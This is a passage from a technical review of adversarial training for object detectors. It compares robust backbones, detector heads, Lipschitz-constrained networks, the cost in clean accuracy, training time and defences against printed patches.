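Yamada and Otani also tried four adversarially trained ResNet-50s, in tests that did not include an attack. The backbone trained with the smallest perturbations was the best of the four on corrupted ImageNet images, but its detector suffered the largest relative drop on corrupted COCO images. Backbones trained with larger perturbations gave smaller relative drops but lower clean accuracy. Yamada and Otani concluded that the backbones' robustness does not transfer to detection. The evidence is more mixed, because although the ranking on ImageNet did not carry over, adversarial pre-training still affected the finished detector.

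### FROD: a robust backbone with ordinary training

*FROD* (Awais, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) trained RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, with an adversarially robust backbone on clean VOC images. It then attacked the detector's classification loss with ten PGD steps at ε = 8.

| Backbone and training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone, three of its four blocks retrained | 64.8 | 0.01 |
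| Robust backbone, three blocks retrained | 59.6 | 0.39 |
| Robust backbone, FROD without updated batch normalization | 64.1 | 10.2 |
| Robust backbone, full FROD | 67.1 | 20.3 |
| FROD with imitation loss and late adversarial training | 64.8 | 25.2 |

Swapping in the robust backbone alone achieved almost nothing, which is consistent with Chen, Xie and colleagues' claim that ordinary training can erase what a backbone learned earlier. FROD limits this loss by retraining at most one of the backbone's four blocks and letting the batch-normalization layers adapt to the new dataset. It reaches about 20% without training the detector on any attacked images. Awais and colleagues found that each additional retrained block lowered robustness and raised clean accuracy.

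The last row adds two components. The imitation loss penalises the backbone for drifting from a frozen copy of itself:

$$L_{\text{imi}} = \sum_{l}\big\|f^{\,l}_\theta(x)-f^{\,l}_{\theta'}(x)\big\|_p,$$

where $f^{\,l}_\theta$ is the output of block $l$ in the current backbone and $f^{\,l}_{\theta'}$ is the output of the same block in the copy. Late adversarial training starts at epoch 30 of 50 and uses single-step attacks. Most of the gain probably comes from the attacked images. Varying the weight of the imitation loss from 0.1 to 1 hardly changed the scores, and the published comparison has no run with the weight set to zero.

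In this late phase, the choice of loss did make a difference. Attacking the classification loss gave 25.2%, compared with 21.6% for box regression and 21.2% for the sum of the two. The test also used a classification attack, which favours training on such attacks. Awais and colleagues suggest that this training also suits a backbone pre-trained only on classification attacks.

Their comparison with earlier methods needs correction. The scores for MTD and CWAT match those that Chen and colleagues reported for SSD, so the comparison mixes detectors. They also write that FROD outperforms CWAT under attack on VOC, but their table gives 20.2% for FROD and 22.4% for CWAT. On COCO, the comparison understates FROD's lead on clean images. It lists CWAT's score of 23.7% as COCO AP, next to FROD's 24.9%, but Chen and colleagues measured that score at an IoU of 0.5, where FROD scores 41.5%.

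FROD's VOC score falls from 49.8% under one FGSM step to 20.2% under ten PGD steps, so a stronger attack, such as twenty steps, might lower its scores further. But the adversarially trained version scored 57.6% under attacks transferred from a Faster R-CNN, compared with 25.2% under direct attack. There is therefore no sign here that the defence merely hides its gradients.

FROD and Li and colleagues both tested Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on VOC at ε = 8, so their results can be roughly compared. FROD scored 69.6% on clean images and 16.9% under attack, and its version with late adversarial training scored 66.9% and 25.0%. Li and colleagues' recipe scored 69.7% and 32.2%, against an attack with twice as many steps. Other training settings differ, but adversarial training from the start seems to preserve or add robustness that FROD's version lacks, with no visible loss of clean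 accuracy.

These experiments suggest that a backbone stays robust if its weights are kept close to their starting values, and that training on attacked images helps further. To test this directly, one could train the same detector twice from the same robust backbone, once on clean images and once on attacked images, with the same learning rates, and measure its robustness to both attacks and natural corruption each time.

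### Stronger and larger robust backbones

Li and colleagues tested whether a more robust backbone gives a more robust detector, using ConvNeXt-T, a newer network with about as many parameters as ResNet-50. They had two sets of adversarially pre-trained weights for it, which allows a comparison within the same architecture. The detector scores are AP50 for Faster R-CNN on COCO at ε = 4.

| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack | Detector, clean | Detector, classification attack |
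|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, weaker pre-training | 44.4 | 52.9 | 29.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T, stronger pre-training | 48.8 | 55.4 | 32.4 |

Each extra point of robust ImageNet accuracy goes with a little over half a point for the attacked detector. Both ConvNeXt-T rows use the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference between them. But better pre-training also raised the clean score, so the detector may have gained from generally better features as well as more robust ones. On COCO, the recipe beat adversarial training from a clean backbone by 7 to 9 points under the classification attack on all three detector designs that Li and colleagues tried.

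All of these backbones are small by current standards. Li and colleagues lengthened ConvNeXt-T slightly and shrank the heads to compensate, which added 0.8 to 1.6 points under the classification attack. They called for much larger adversarial pre-training, but nobody seems to have published a detector with a much larger adversarially trained backbone in 2025 or 2026. *PBCAT* (2025), which trains detectors against patches, uses the same three detector designs as Li and colleagues, and *LipSSD* uses the older SSD.

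Evidence from natural corruption suggests that a larger backbone would help. *Robust Onion* (2026) reviews studies that attribute robustness mainly to the backbone, including one in which replacing the small transformer Swin-T with the larger Swin-L made a detector more robust. Yamada and Otani found that larger Swin backbones generally lost less accuracy under corruption, but their largest model did worse than a medium-sized one until it was pre-trained on more data. Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, so a larger robust backbone may require a dataset much larger than the standard ImageNet.

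## Two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors compared

Li and colleagues trained a two-stage detector (Faster R-CNN), a one-stage detector (FCOS) and a transformer detector (DN-DETR) on COCO, and a robust backbone improved all three. The detectors had the same backbone and much the same training, so the remaining differences in robustness should come mostly from the head. Those differences are small under attacks on the class scores and much larger under attacks on the boxes.

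### Scores under three attacks

The table gives AP50 on COCO at ε = 4, after 20 attack steps.

| Backbone | Detector | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| | FCOS | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| | DN-DETR | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Faster R-CNN | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| | FCOS | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
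| | DN-DETR | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |

Under the classification attack, the three designs score within 2.5 points of each other with ResNet-50 and within 0.7 with ConvNeXt-T. Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. No design leads consistently. DN-DETR is ahead with ResNet-50 but comes last with the less robust of the two sets of ConvNeXt-T weights, at 28.9% against 29.8% for Faster R-CNN and 29.5% for FCOS. Without adversarial training, all three score below 2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the head may not be critical once the backbone is robust.

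Under the class-wise attack, Faster R-CNN scores more than 5 points above FCOS with either backbone, which seems to contradict this. But Faster R-CNN does better under this attack than under the classification attack, while the other two do slightly worse. Adding the box loss apparently weakens the attack on Faster R-CNN, perhaps because the gradients of its two losses conflict more. If we take each detector's lowest score over the three attacks, the gap between the best and worst designs is 3.4 points with ResNet-50 and 2.0 with ConvNeXt-T.

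### Why the boxes hold up better in some designs

The detectors differ more under the regression attack, especially at a stricter IoU threshold. On clean images, their AP75 scores are within two points of each other with either backbone. Under the regression attack, AP75 with ResNet-50 is 17.0% for Faster R-CNN, 25.0% for DN-DETR and 28.0% for FCOS. With ConvNeXt-T, the scores are 20.8%, 28.2% and 32.2%. Switching from Faster R-CNN to FCOS therefore raises AP75 under attack by about 11 points, while switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T raises it by only 3 or 4.

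DN-DETR's accuracy under the regression attack also depends little on whether the backbone is robust. When Li and colleagues started from backbones trained only on clean images, DN-DETR had an AP50 of 43.6% under this attack, about 10 points above Faster R-CNN and FCOS. Starting from a robust backbone instead added 0.2 points to DN-DETR, 6.8 to Faster R-CNN and 10.5 to FCOS.

Li and colleagues don't explain these differences, but they may come from how each design produces its boxes. The second stage of Faster R-CNN works on features cropped from inside a proposal, so an attack that shifts the proposal gives that stage both the wrong starting position and the wrong part of the image. FCOS predicts a box directly from each location on the feature map, and DN-DETR's prediction slots can draw on the whole image, so neither depends on such a crop. Adjusting boxes repeatedly is a less likely cause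 on its own, since DN-DETR also refines its boxes over several layers. One could test this explanation by attacking Faster R-CNN but giving its second stage the proposals from the clean image.

The comparison may also be uneven, because detectors define the regression loss differently. Some penalise errors in the offsets, while others, such as Choi and Tian's YOLOv4, use a loss based on IoU. A regression attack therefore maximises a somewhat different quantity on each design, and part of the gap could come from how well that quantity matches the benchmark.

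### Which errors the attack causes

Li and colleagues used COCO's error-analysis tool to find out how the detectors fail. The tool redraws the precision–recall curve several times, each time ignoring one more kind of error: first loose boxes, then confusion with similar classes, confusion with other classes, and background reported as an object. The area gained under the curve at each step measures how much that kind of error lowers average precision. Any area still missing at the end is due to missed objects.

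In the earlier example with four dogs and five reports, AP50 was 0.69. If the third report, with an IoU of 0.38, is a loose box around the fourth dog, counting loose boxes as correct raises AP to 1.00, so the tool attributes the whole loss of 0.31 to localization. If the third report is a patch of grass instead, removing the background errors raises AP only to 0.75, and the remaining loss of 0.25 is due to the missed dog.

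Missed objects and background errors dominated in all three detectors under the classification attack, which supports the view that the heads fail in similar ways under this attack. The attack also makes these errors likely because it maximises a loss that covers the decision between object and background. Li and colleagues did not break down the errors for the regression attack, where the designs differ most and loose boxes should account for more of the loss.

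### Attacks carried from one detector to another

If an attack works mainly by corrupting the backbone's features, it should also harm a detector that has the same backbone but a different head. Li and colleagues tested this by generating altered images against each of their six trained detectors and running the other five on them. The table gives AP50 on these images for two of the detectors, which score 49.1% and 55.4% on clean images.

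| Detector used to make the attack | Target: DN-DETR with ResNet-50 | Target: Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| FCOS with the target's backbone | 34.0 | 36.3 |
| The target's design with the other backbone | 35.3 | 41.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily between heads than between backbones. The results in both columns support this, but by very different margins. For Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T, changing the backbone weakens the attack by 8.6 points and changing the head weakens it by 3.9. For DN-DETR with ResNet-50, the figures are 7.6 and 6.3, so the head matters almost as much. The gap may be smaller there because the attack from the other backbone was made on ConvNeXt-T, the more robust of the two, and attacks made on robust networks may transfer better.

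Shared weights could explain part of the result. The three ResNet-50 detectors all started from the same robust classifier, and the recipe kept their backbones close to it. An attack transferred between them therefore targets nearly the same backbone weights, while switching to a different backbone changes the architecture, weights and pre-training. Testing transfer between two ResNet-50 detectors whose backbones had independent adversarial pre-training would show how much of the transfer comes from the architecture alone.

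Other studies report varying results on whether attacks transfer to transformers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) found that modern attacks largely fail to transfer to transformer-based detectors such as DINO, a descendant of DETR. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports high success rates for adversarial images made on the large one-stage detector YOLOv8x and tested on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a model with a Swin Transformer backbone. The two studies use different attacks and targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

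Poor transfer would help only against an attacker who has no access to the detector or a closely related model. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* found that attacks transferred strongly among DETR variants and that attention gave no extra protection. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn and colleagues (2025) successfully attacked twelve large detection transformers on COCO.

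### Moving computation from the head to the backbone

Li and colleagues designed the slightly longer ConvNeXt-T mentioned in the previous section to build better detectors, reasoning that the backbone matters more than the head. They extended the third of its four stages from 9 blocks to 12 and adversarially pre-trained the longer network separately. To offset the extra computation, they cut the heads of Faster R-CNN and FCOS from 256 channels to 192 and removed three of the six encoder layers in DN-DETR's head. The table shows each value before and after the change, with computation in billions of operations per image.

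| | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, backbone | 91.0 → 105.4 | 91.0 → 105.4 | 91.0 → 105.4 |
| Computation, head | 118.1 → 64.3 | 119.0 → 68.0 | 12.4 → 8.8 |
| Images per second | 25.4 → 25.6 | 24.5 → 25.3 | 20.0 → 20.1 |
| AP50, classification attack | 32.4 → 33.3 | 31.7 → 33.3 | 32.0 → 32.8 |
| AP50, regression attack | 46.4 → 47.3 | 50.8 → 52.2 | 47.4 → 47.8 |
| AP50, class-wise attack | 35.9 → 37.1 | 30.4 → 31.9 | 30.9 → 31.7 |

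The redesign raises every score in the table without slowing any detector, so it is useful in practice. The results are weaker evidence that the backbone matters more for robustness in particular, because AP50 on clean images also rose by 1.0 to 1.2 points, about as much as under attack. The new detectors may just be better in general. DN-DETR's total computation also increased, because its head already used so little that there was not much to cut.

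Li and colleagues lengthened the backbone and shrank the head only in combination. A fuller test would also have tried each change separately. They report a single score for each detector, without repeated runs, so random variation could account for some of the smaller gains.

### How far the conclusion holds

The claim that the head matters little rests on one group's experiments with three detectors. With a ConvNeXt-T backbone, all three have between 36 and 48 million parameters, and both backbones tested are convolutional. A detector's size may matter more than its type. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, larger versions of YOLOv8 withstood the attack better than smaller ones, although none had adversarial training.

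The comparison also leaves out the YOLO family. Choi and Tian found that the separate objectness output of YOLOv4's head was by far its weakest point. This weakness doesn't carry over in the same form to every later version, since YOLOv10 no longer has an objectness score.

The COCO results suggest that, with a robust backbone of this size, the choice among these three heads has little effect on how many objects the detector finds and labels correctly under a classification attack, but a large effect on how well the boxes fit under a regression attack.

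### Limiting how much a network can amplify a change

*LipSSD* directly limits how much a change to the pixels can grow from layer to layer, without training on attacked images. A network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image $x$ and change $\delta$. If no layer can enlarge a change, neither can the whole network.

The most that a convolution can enlarge its input is its largest singular value. Dividing the weights by that value would bring the limit to 1, but it would also leave other singular values well below 1, and the training gradient would fade over many layers. LipSSD instead pushes all the singular values of a layer's reshaped weight matrix $M$ towards 1 by repeating

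$$M \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}M - \tfrac{1}{2}MM^{\top}M.$$

Each step turns a singular value $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. LipSSD also replaces the usual ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, with GroupSort, which only reorders values within small groups. One pooling layer can still triple a change in its input. The part of the head that predicts boxes has no limit on how much it can amplify a change, because it is unclear how well constrained networks can do regression.

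A temperature $\tau$ in the classification loss controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With two classes whose scores differ by 0.5, the correct class has a probability of 99% at $\tau=10$ but only 62% at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=1$, training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart. A wider gap is harder for an attack to reverse because the attack can change the scores by only a limited amount.

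On PASCAL VOC, LipSSD scores 56.6% on clean images and 16.6% under a classification attack with an overall budget of 3. An ordinary SSD scores 78.7% and 1.8%. SLipSSD, a looser version of LipSSD that rescales each convolution's output, scores 65.1% and 7.4%. The paper also compares SLipSSD with adversarial training at a budget of 5, using MTD to train both an ordinary SSD and SLipSSD. The last three columns show results under attacks that try to invent objects, hide them or change their labels.

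| Detector | Clean | Classification | Regression | DAG | Invent | Hide | Relabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training alone is far more robust than SLipSSD alone, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Combining them helps by up to 15 points against the four attacks that MTD did not train on, but most of the gain is against relabelling, the mildest attack in the table. The combination's lowest score is 13.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary SSD with MTD, whose lowest is 15.1%. The table doesn't include the stricter LipSSD, so how it compares with adversarial training at this budget is unknown.

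The constraint also makes FCOS more robust. On KITTI, with a budget of 1, it raised FCOS's score under the classification attack from 35.1% to 69.0% and SSD's from 22.9% to 65.3%, while clean accuracy fell by 4 points for FCOS and 3 for SSD. These attacks are much weaker than the ones on VOC. A budget of 1 spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 KITTI image changes each value by only 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with about 1.5 for a budget of 3 on VOC.

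The type of detector can limit which defences are available. *LipSSD* leaves out transformers because constraining self-attention is an open problem, and it describes the proposal stage of two-stage detectors and some YOLO modules as harder to control. The constraint also rules out ordinary pre-trained weights, which may explain part of the drop in clean accuracy on VOC. Combining this method with the benefits of pre-training would require a constrained backbone pre-trained on ImageNet.

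### Adversarial training of newer detectors

Few researchers have repeated the comparison of detector types on newer models. Winter and colleagues come closest, with a benchmark that measures localization and classification errors separately. They found that training on a mix of strong attacks with different goals, such as displacing boxes and changing labels, gave more robustness than training on any one attack. Such a mix would be a good way to train detector types for comparison, because a single training attack may suit one type better.

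Work on current YOLO detectors mostly concerns adversarial patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) trains YOLOv10 by pasting a randomly chosen patch onto people in the training images, and *AdROD* tests its defence on a small YOLO and a light Faster R-CNN. *KDAT* (Levi et al., 2025) tunes Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector DETR, and reports gains of 10 to 15 mAP points on attacked images.

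*A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) fine-tuned the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLOX and the transformer-based DETR for 150 epochs on images with simulated interference. All three became significantly more robust, while fine-tuning on clean images helped little. Adversarial training can therefore work on all three types, though simulated interference is probably easier to resist than an attack computed from the detector's gradients.

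Open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever classes the user names, seem to have no published adversarial training results. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) tested several of them on naturally corrupted images. Grounding DINO, a transformer, did best in complex scenes, and the one-stage YOLO-World did best in simple ones. These results are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform under attack. Adversarial training would also be harder for these detectors because it would have to protect classes that never appeared in the training data.

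## What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy and training time

To measure how much clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) a detector loses through adversarial training, researchers train one copy ordinarily and another adversarially, then compare their clean scores. Zhang and Wang did this on COCO for an SSD with a VGG-16 backbone. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the detector scored 39.8% after ordinary training and 27.8% after adversarial training with MTD, a loss of 12 points, or 30% of the original score. MTD raised its score under the RAP attack from 2.8% to 16.5%.

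An adversarially trained detector should be compared with an ordinary one of the same architecture, because a new detector can lose a lot of clean accuracy to adversarial training and still match an older ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (2026) pairs each robust classifier with a standard one of the same or a similar architecture, and still finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy. Papers on detectors often omit the ordinary version. Zhang and Wang, for example, list clean COCO scores for five other detectors trained with MTD, from 18.0% to 24.7%, but none for their ordinary versions.

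### The cost on COCO

Li and colleagues report the best figures, covering standard and adversarially trained versions of three detectors with ResNet-50 backbones. The table gives COCO AP on clean images. Adversarial training used ε = 4 and started from either an ordinary backbone or an adversarially pre-trained one.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | Adversarial, robust backbone | Remaining cost |
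|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40.5 | 24.4 | 29.9 | 10.6 |
| FCOS | 41.9 | 22.6 | 30.5 | 11.4 |
| DN-DETR | 41.4 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 9.6 |

Starting from a robust backbone recovers between a quarter and two fifths of the lost clean accuracy. The detectors still lose roughly 10 to 11 points, about a quarter of their score with ordinary training.

Part of the loss comes from boxes that fit the objects less closely. Faster R-CNN loses 21% of its AP50 but 28% of its AP75, and the other two detectors show a smaller gap in the same direction. Losses are also largest for small objects. The next table gives the share of clean AP that each detector loses at each object size, calculated from the same results with the robust backbone.

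| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| FCOS | 38% | 27% | 25% |
| DN-DETR | 36% | 25% | 20% |

With the newer ConvNeXt-T backbone, the three detectors reach 34.2 to 35.6 AP after adversarial training. Li and colleagues give no scores for the same detectors trained normally, so we don't know how much clean accuracy they lost. Comparing them with the normally trained ResNet-50 detectors would probably understate the loss, since a better backbone should improve normally trained detectors too.

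The loss in clean accuracy can be reduced without changing the architecture. Li and colleagues compared two sets of adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt-T weights, and the more robust set gave a higher clean AP, by 1.7 points for Faster R-CNN, 1.8 for FCOS and 0.3 for DN-DETR. The loss relative to a normally trained detector therefore fell by the same amounts, whatever that detector would score.

### How much robustness a lost point buys

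Li and colleagues' PASCAL VOC scores for free adversarial training also show how much robustness a detector gains for each point of clean accuracy it loses. In the table, $m$ is the number of updates on each batch, and the last two columns compare each row with the one above.

| Training | Clean AP50 | AP50, classification attack | Change, clean | Change, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | – | – |
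| Free, $m=2$ | 75.7 | 25.7 | −4.7 | +25.6 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 69.7 | 32.2 | −6.0 | +6.5 |
| Free, $m=6$ | 64.7 | 31.1 | −5.0 | −1.1 |

Robustness rises by more than five points for each of the first 4.7 points of clean accuracy lost, and by about one point for each of the next 6. It doesn't rise over the last 5.

At $m=6$, the detector probably makes too few passes through the dataset to learn either task well. That doesn't explain the $m=4$ scores, because ten-step PGD gave almost the same scores without reducing the number of passes.

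A single pair of clean and robust scores does not show how one trades off against the other. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that recognise where a photograph was taken, and measures how robust they can become within a fixed drop in clean score. With a limit of 5 points, plain adversarial training produced no usable model, while the paper's own method, ARAFT, reached robust scores of 47.3 and 55.3 on its two networks. Plain adversarial training eventually produced more robust models than ARAFT, but only after losing 13 to 14 points of clean score.

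By the same test, someone willing to lose 5 points of clean accuracy on VOC would choose $m=2$, and someone willing to lose 11 would choose $m=4$. Nobody would choose $m=6$, whatever their limit. Comparing methods such as MTD and CWAT at the same loss of clean accuracy would also be fairer than comparing one finished model of each.

### Too little data

If a shortage of detection images causes the drop in clean accuracy, training on more attacked images should reduce it. Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet reduces the drop on VOC from 21.9 points to 10.7.

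The amount of detection data doesn't predict the loss of clean accuracy as well. With the robust backbone, Faster R-CNN loses 21% of its clean AP50 on COCO and only 13% on VOC, even though COCO has seven times as many training images and Li and colleagues used half the perturbation budget on it. COCO also has four times as many classes and is harder for ordinary detectors, so the difficulty of the task must matter at least as much as the number of images.

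### Too little capacity

A network that has to handle both clean and attacked images may need more parameters than one that sees only clean images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) provides some evidence from classifiers trained on a mixture of clean images and attacks of different strengths. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 92.1% of clean images and 43.5% of images attacked at ε = 8. The much larger WideResNet-28-10, trained on the same mixture, reached 94.2% and 48.3%.

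The larger network is better on both measures, but larger networks usually do better after ordinary training as well. Without ordinarily trained versions of both networks, the comparison doesn't show that the larger one lost less clean accuracy to adversarial training.

The same experiments also varied the share of clean images in the mixture. Doubling the weight on clean images raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.7 points and its accuracy at ε = 8 by 1.4. For the larger network, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but accuracy at ε = 8 fell by 1.6. Adjusting the mixture may therefore recover some of the lost clean accuracy without a larger network.

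The evidence that limited capacity causes the drop in clean accuracy is weaker for detectors. Improving ConvNeXt-T's pre-training reduced the drop without adding parameters, so capacity can't be the only limit on these detectors. A much larger detector might still lose less clean accuracy.

### Useful features that are easy to attack

A third explanation is that ordinary training relies on features that adversarial training has to give up. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this can force a trade-off in a simple setting. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version with concrete numbers. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, say for dog and cat, and the classifier sees one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

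$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.9\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.1\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{10\,y}{\sqrt d},\,1\right).$$

When $d = 10{,}000$, each weak feature averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, so a single one is nearly useless. The sum of all $d$ weak features averages 1,000 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 100, so a classifier that adds them up is almost never wrong.

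An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can lower a dog's weak features to the average values for a cat, which makes their sum almost always wrong. The same attack only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. This robust classifier's clean accuracy is 10 points lower than that of the classifier that adds up the weak features.

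More data wouldn't help, because the strong feature itself is wrong for one example in ten. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) likewise reports that, for such examples, the trade-off remains even with infinite data and an optimal classifier. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reports that, in an idealised case, the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features. Giving up non-robust features that contribute little to accuracy lowers it only slightly.

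The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.05, the weak features would still average 0.05 for dogs, their sum would remain reliable, and the model could keep using them. This is consistent with Det-AdvProp, which trains at ε = 1 and slightly improves accuracy on clean images.

The example is far simpler than a detector, but it suggests that adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy most where detectors depend on fine detail. Consistent with this, small objects lose the largest share of their AP. A dog 20 pixels wide has little coarse shape for the detector to use once its fine texture becomes unreliable. However, small objects are harder to detect in general, so too little data or capacity could produce the same pattern.

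Adversarial training should also reduce clean accuracy less where coarse shape is enough to detect an object. *PBCAT* tested Faster R-CNNs trained on COCO on the Inria dataset, which consists largely of photographs of people standing upright. An ordinary detector had an AP50 of 96.2%, and one trained with Li and colleagues' recipe had 95.9%. On synthetic scenes with a computer-generated person, the adversarially trained detector did better, with 92.5% against 86.4%. The same recipe lowers AP50 by about 13 points on COCO as a whole. But people are by far the most common class in COCO, so the data explanation also predicts a small loss for them.

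These results suggest that the loss of clean accuracy has more than one cause. Better pre-training clearly reduces the loss, so part of it is avoidable, and the fragile features may account for some of the rest. One could test this by training ordinary and adversarial copies of a detector on growing fractions of COCO. If the loss comes from too little data, the relative gap in clean accuracy should keep shrinking, whereas if it comes from fragile features, the gap should level off above zero.

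### Reports of smaller costs

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* states that all adversarial training schemes for detectors lowered accuracy. Det-AdvProp, however, did not lower accuracy on clean images, but no published work tests it against attacks. Dong and colleagues reported that RobustDet lost only about 5 points of clean accuracy on COCO, but small-step attacks removed all the robustness of the VOC version, which uses the same design.

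Several papers from 2025 and 2026 also report small losses in clean accuracy, under conditions that differ from those of Li and colleagues. In *LipSSD*, adversarial training with MTD lowers accuracy on clean VOC images by 14.6 points for an ordinary SSD and only 3.9 for SLipSSD. But SLipSSD's constraints had already lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points before adversarial training, so its total loss relative to the ordinary SSD is 17.5 points, more than from adversarial training alone.

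The constraint does not reduce clean accuracy on two easier datasets. SLipSSD scores 80.0% on the driving images of KITTI, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary SSD, and 95.4% compared with 95.1% on LARD, a dataset of airport runways seen from approaching aircraft. *LipSSD* suggests that robustness is harder to achieve on datasets like VOC. These detectors had no adversarial training, and the paper has no COCO results.

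Training against patches seems to reduce clean accuracy less than training against changes to the whole image, at least for finding people. *PBCAT* combines both kinds of training and scores 95.4% on clean Inria images, 0.8 points below the ordinary detector. The paper leaves open whether robustness to physical attacks must reduce clean accuracy. On COCO, *IPG* (2025) kept half of the training images clean to protect accuracy, but its patch-trained detector still scored somewhat lower on clean images than the original.

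None of this shows that the gap of 10 to 11 AP on COCO has narrowed for attacks on the whole image. Winter and colleagues say defences for detectors have progressed more slowly than those for classifiers because evaluation isn't standardised. A shared benchmark could also help measure the loss of clean accuracy if it required a normally trained version of every detector for comparison.

### Training time

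Most of the extra time goes into generating the attacks, so the number of backward passes per weight update gives a rough comparison of training times.

| Training method | Backward passes per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| Free adversarial training | 1 |
| CWAT, fast version | 2 |
| MTD, one attack step per loss | 3 |
| Ten-step PGD on the summed loss | 11 |
| MTD, ten attack steps per loss | 21 to 23 |

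By this count, free training takes about as long as ordinary training. Li and colleagues list the training time of ten-step PGD as "20×" and that of their own 24-epoch schedule as "2×". Both figures are probably multiples of a standard 12-epoch run, so ten-step PGD would take about ten times as long as their recipe, which agrees with the count of 11 passes.

The figure of 23 backward passes for MTD comes from *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, which counts ten to attack each of the two losses, two to choose between the attacked images, and one to update the weights. Choosing only requires computing the two losses, which takes forward passes, so 21 backward passes would be enough. More importantly, Zhang and Wang's original one-step version needs only three.

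Counting backward passes overstates CWAT's speed advantage. By that count, CWAT should be 11.5 times faster than MTD (2 passes against 23), but the measured speed-up was 3.19 times. Against the one-step version of MTD, the expected speed-up is only 1.5 times.

Adversarial pre-training of a robust backbone on ImageNet usually uses two or three PGD steps, so Li and colleagues estimate that it takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training. They expect that free training could remove most of this overhead. Anyone who uses a common architecture can avoid nearly all of this training by downloading public weights, and one backbone can be used in many detectors. A new architecture has no such weights, so Li and colleagues had to repeat the adversarial pre-training themselves when they lengthened ConvNeXt-T.

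## Adversarial training against printed patches

Most of the results so far assume an attacker who can alter every pixel the detector receives. Someone who wants to fool a roadside camera usually can't do that, but they can print a pattern and stick it on a sign, a car roof or a shirt. Training against such patches has the same min-max form as before, but the inner problem is much harder to solve.

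### What a patch attacker can change

A patch replaces part of the image and leaves the rest alone. In a form close to the one in *AdROD*, the attacked image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = (1-M_u)\odot x + M_u\odot T(P).$$

$P$ is the printed pattern, and $T$ resizes, tilts and relights it to match how the camera would see it. The mask $M_u$ is 1 on the patch at position $u$ and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

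A 60 × 60 patch covers only 4% of a 300 × 300 image. But if it changes each pixel value it covers by half the possible range, the L2 norm of the change is about three times the maximum that ε = 8 allows across the whole image.

The attacker cannot precisely control how a printed pattern will look to the camera, so the pattern has to work with the printer's colours, in different weather, and at every distance and angle from which the camera sees it. Attackers therefore maximise the average loss over many random transformations $T$, a technique called expectation over transformation, and add terms that favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

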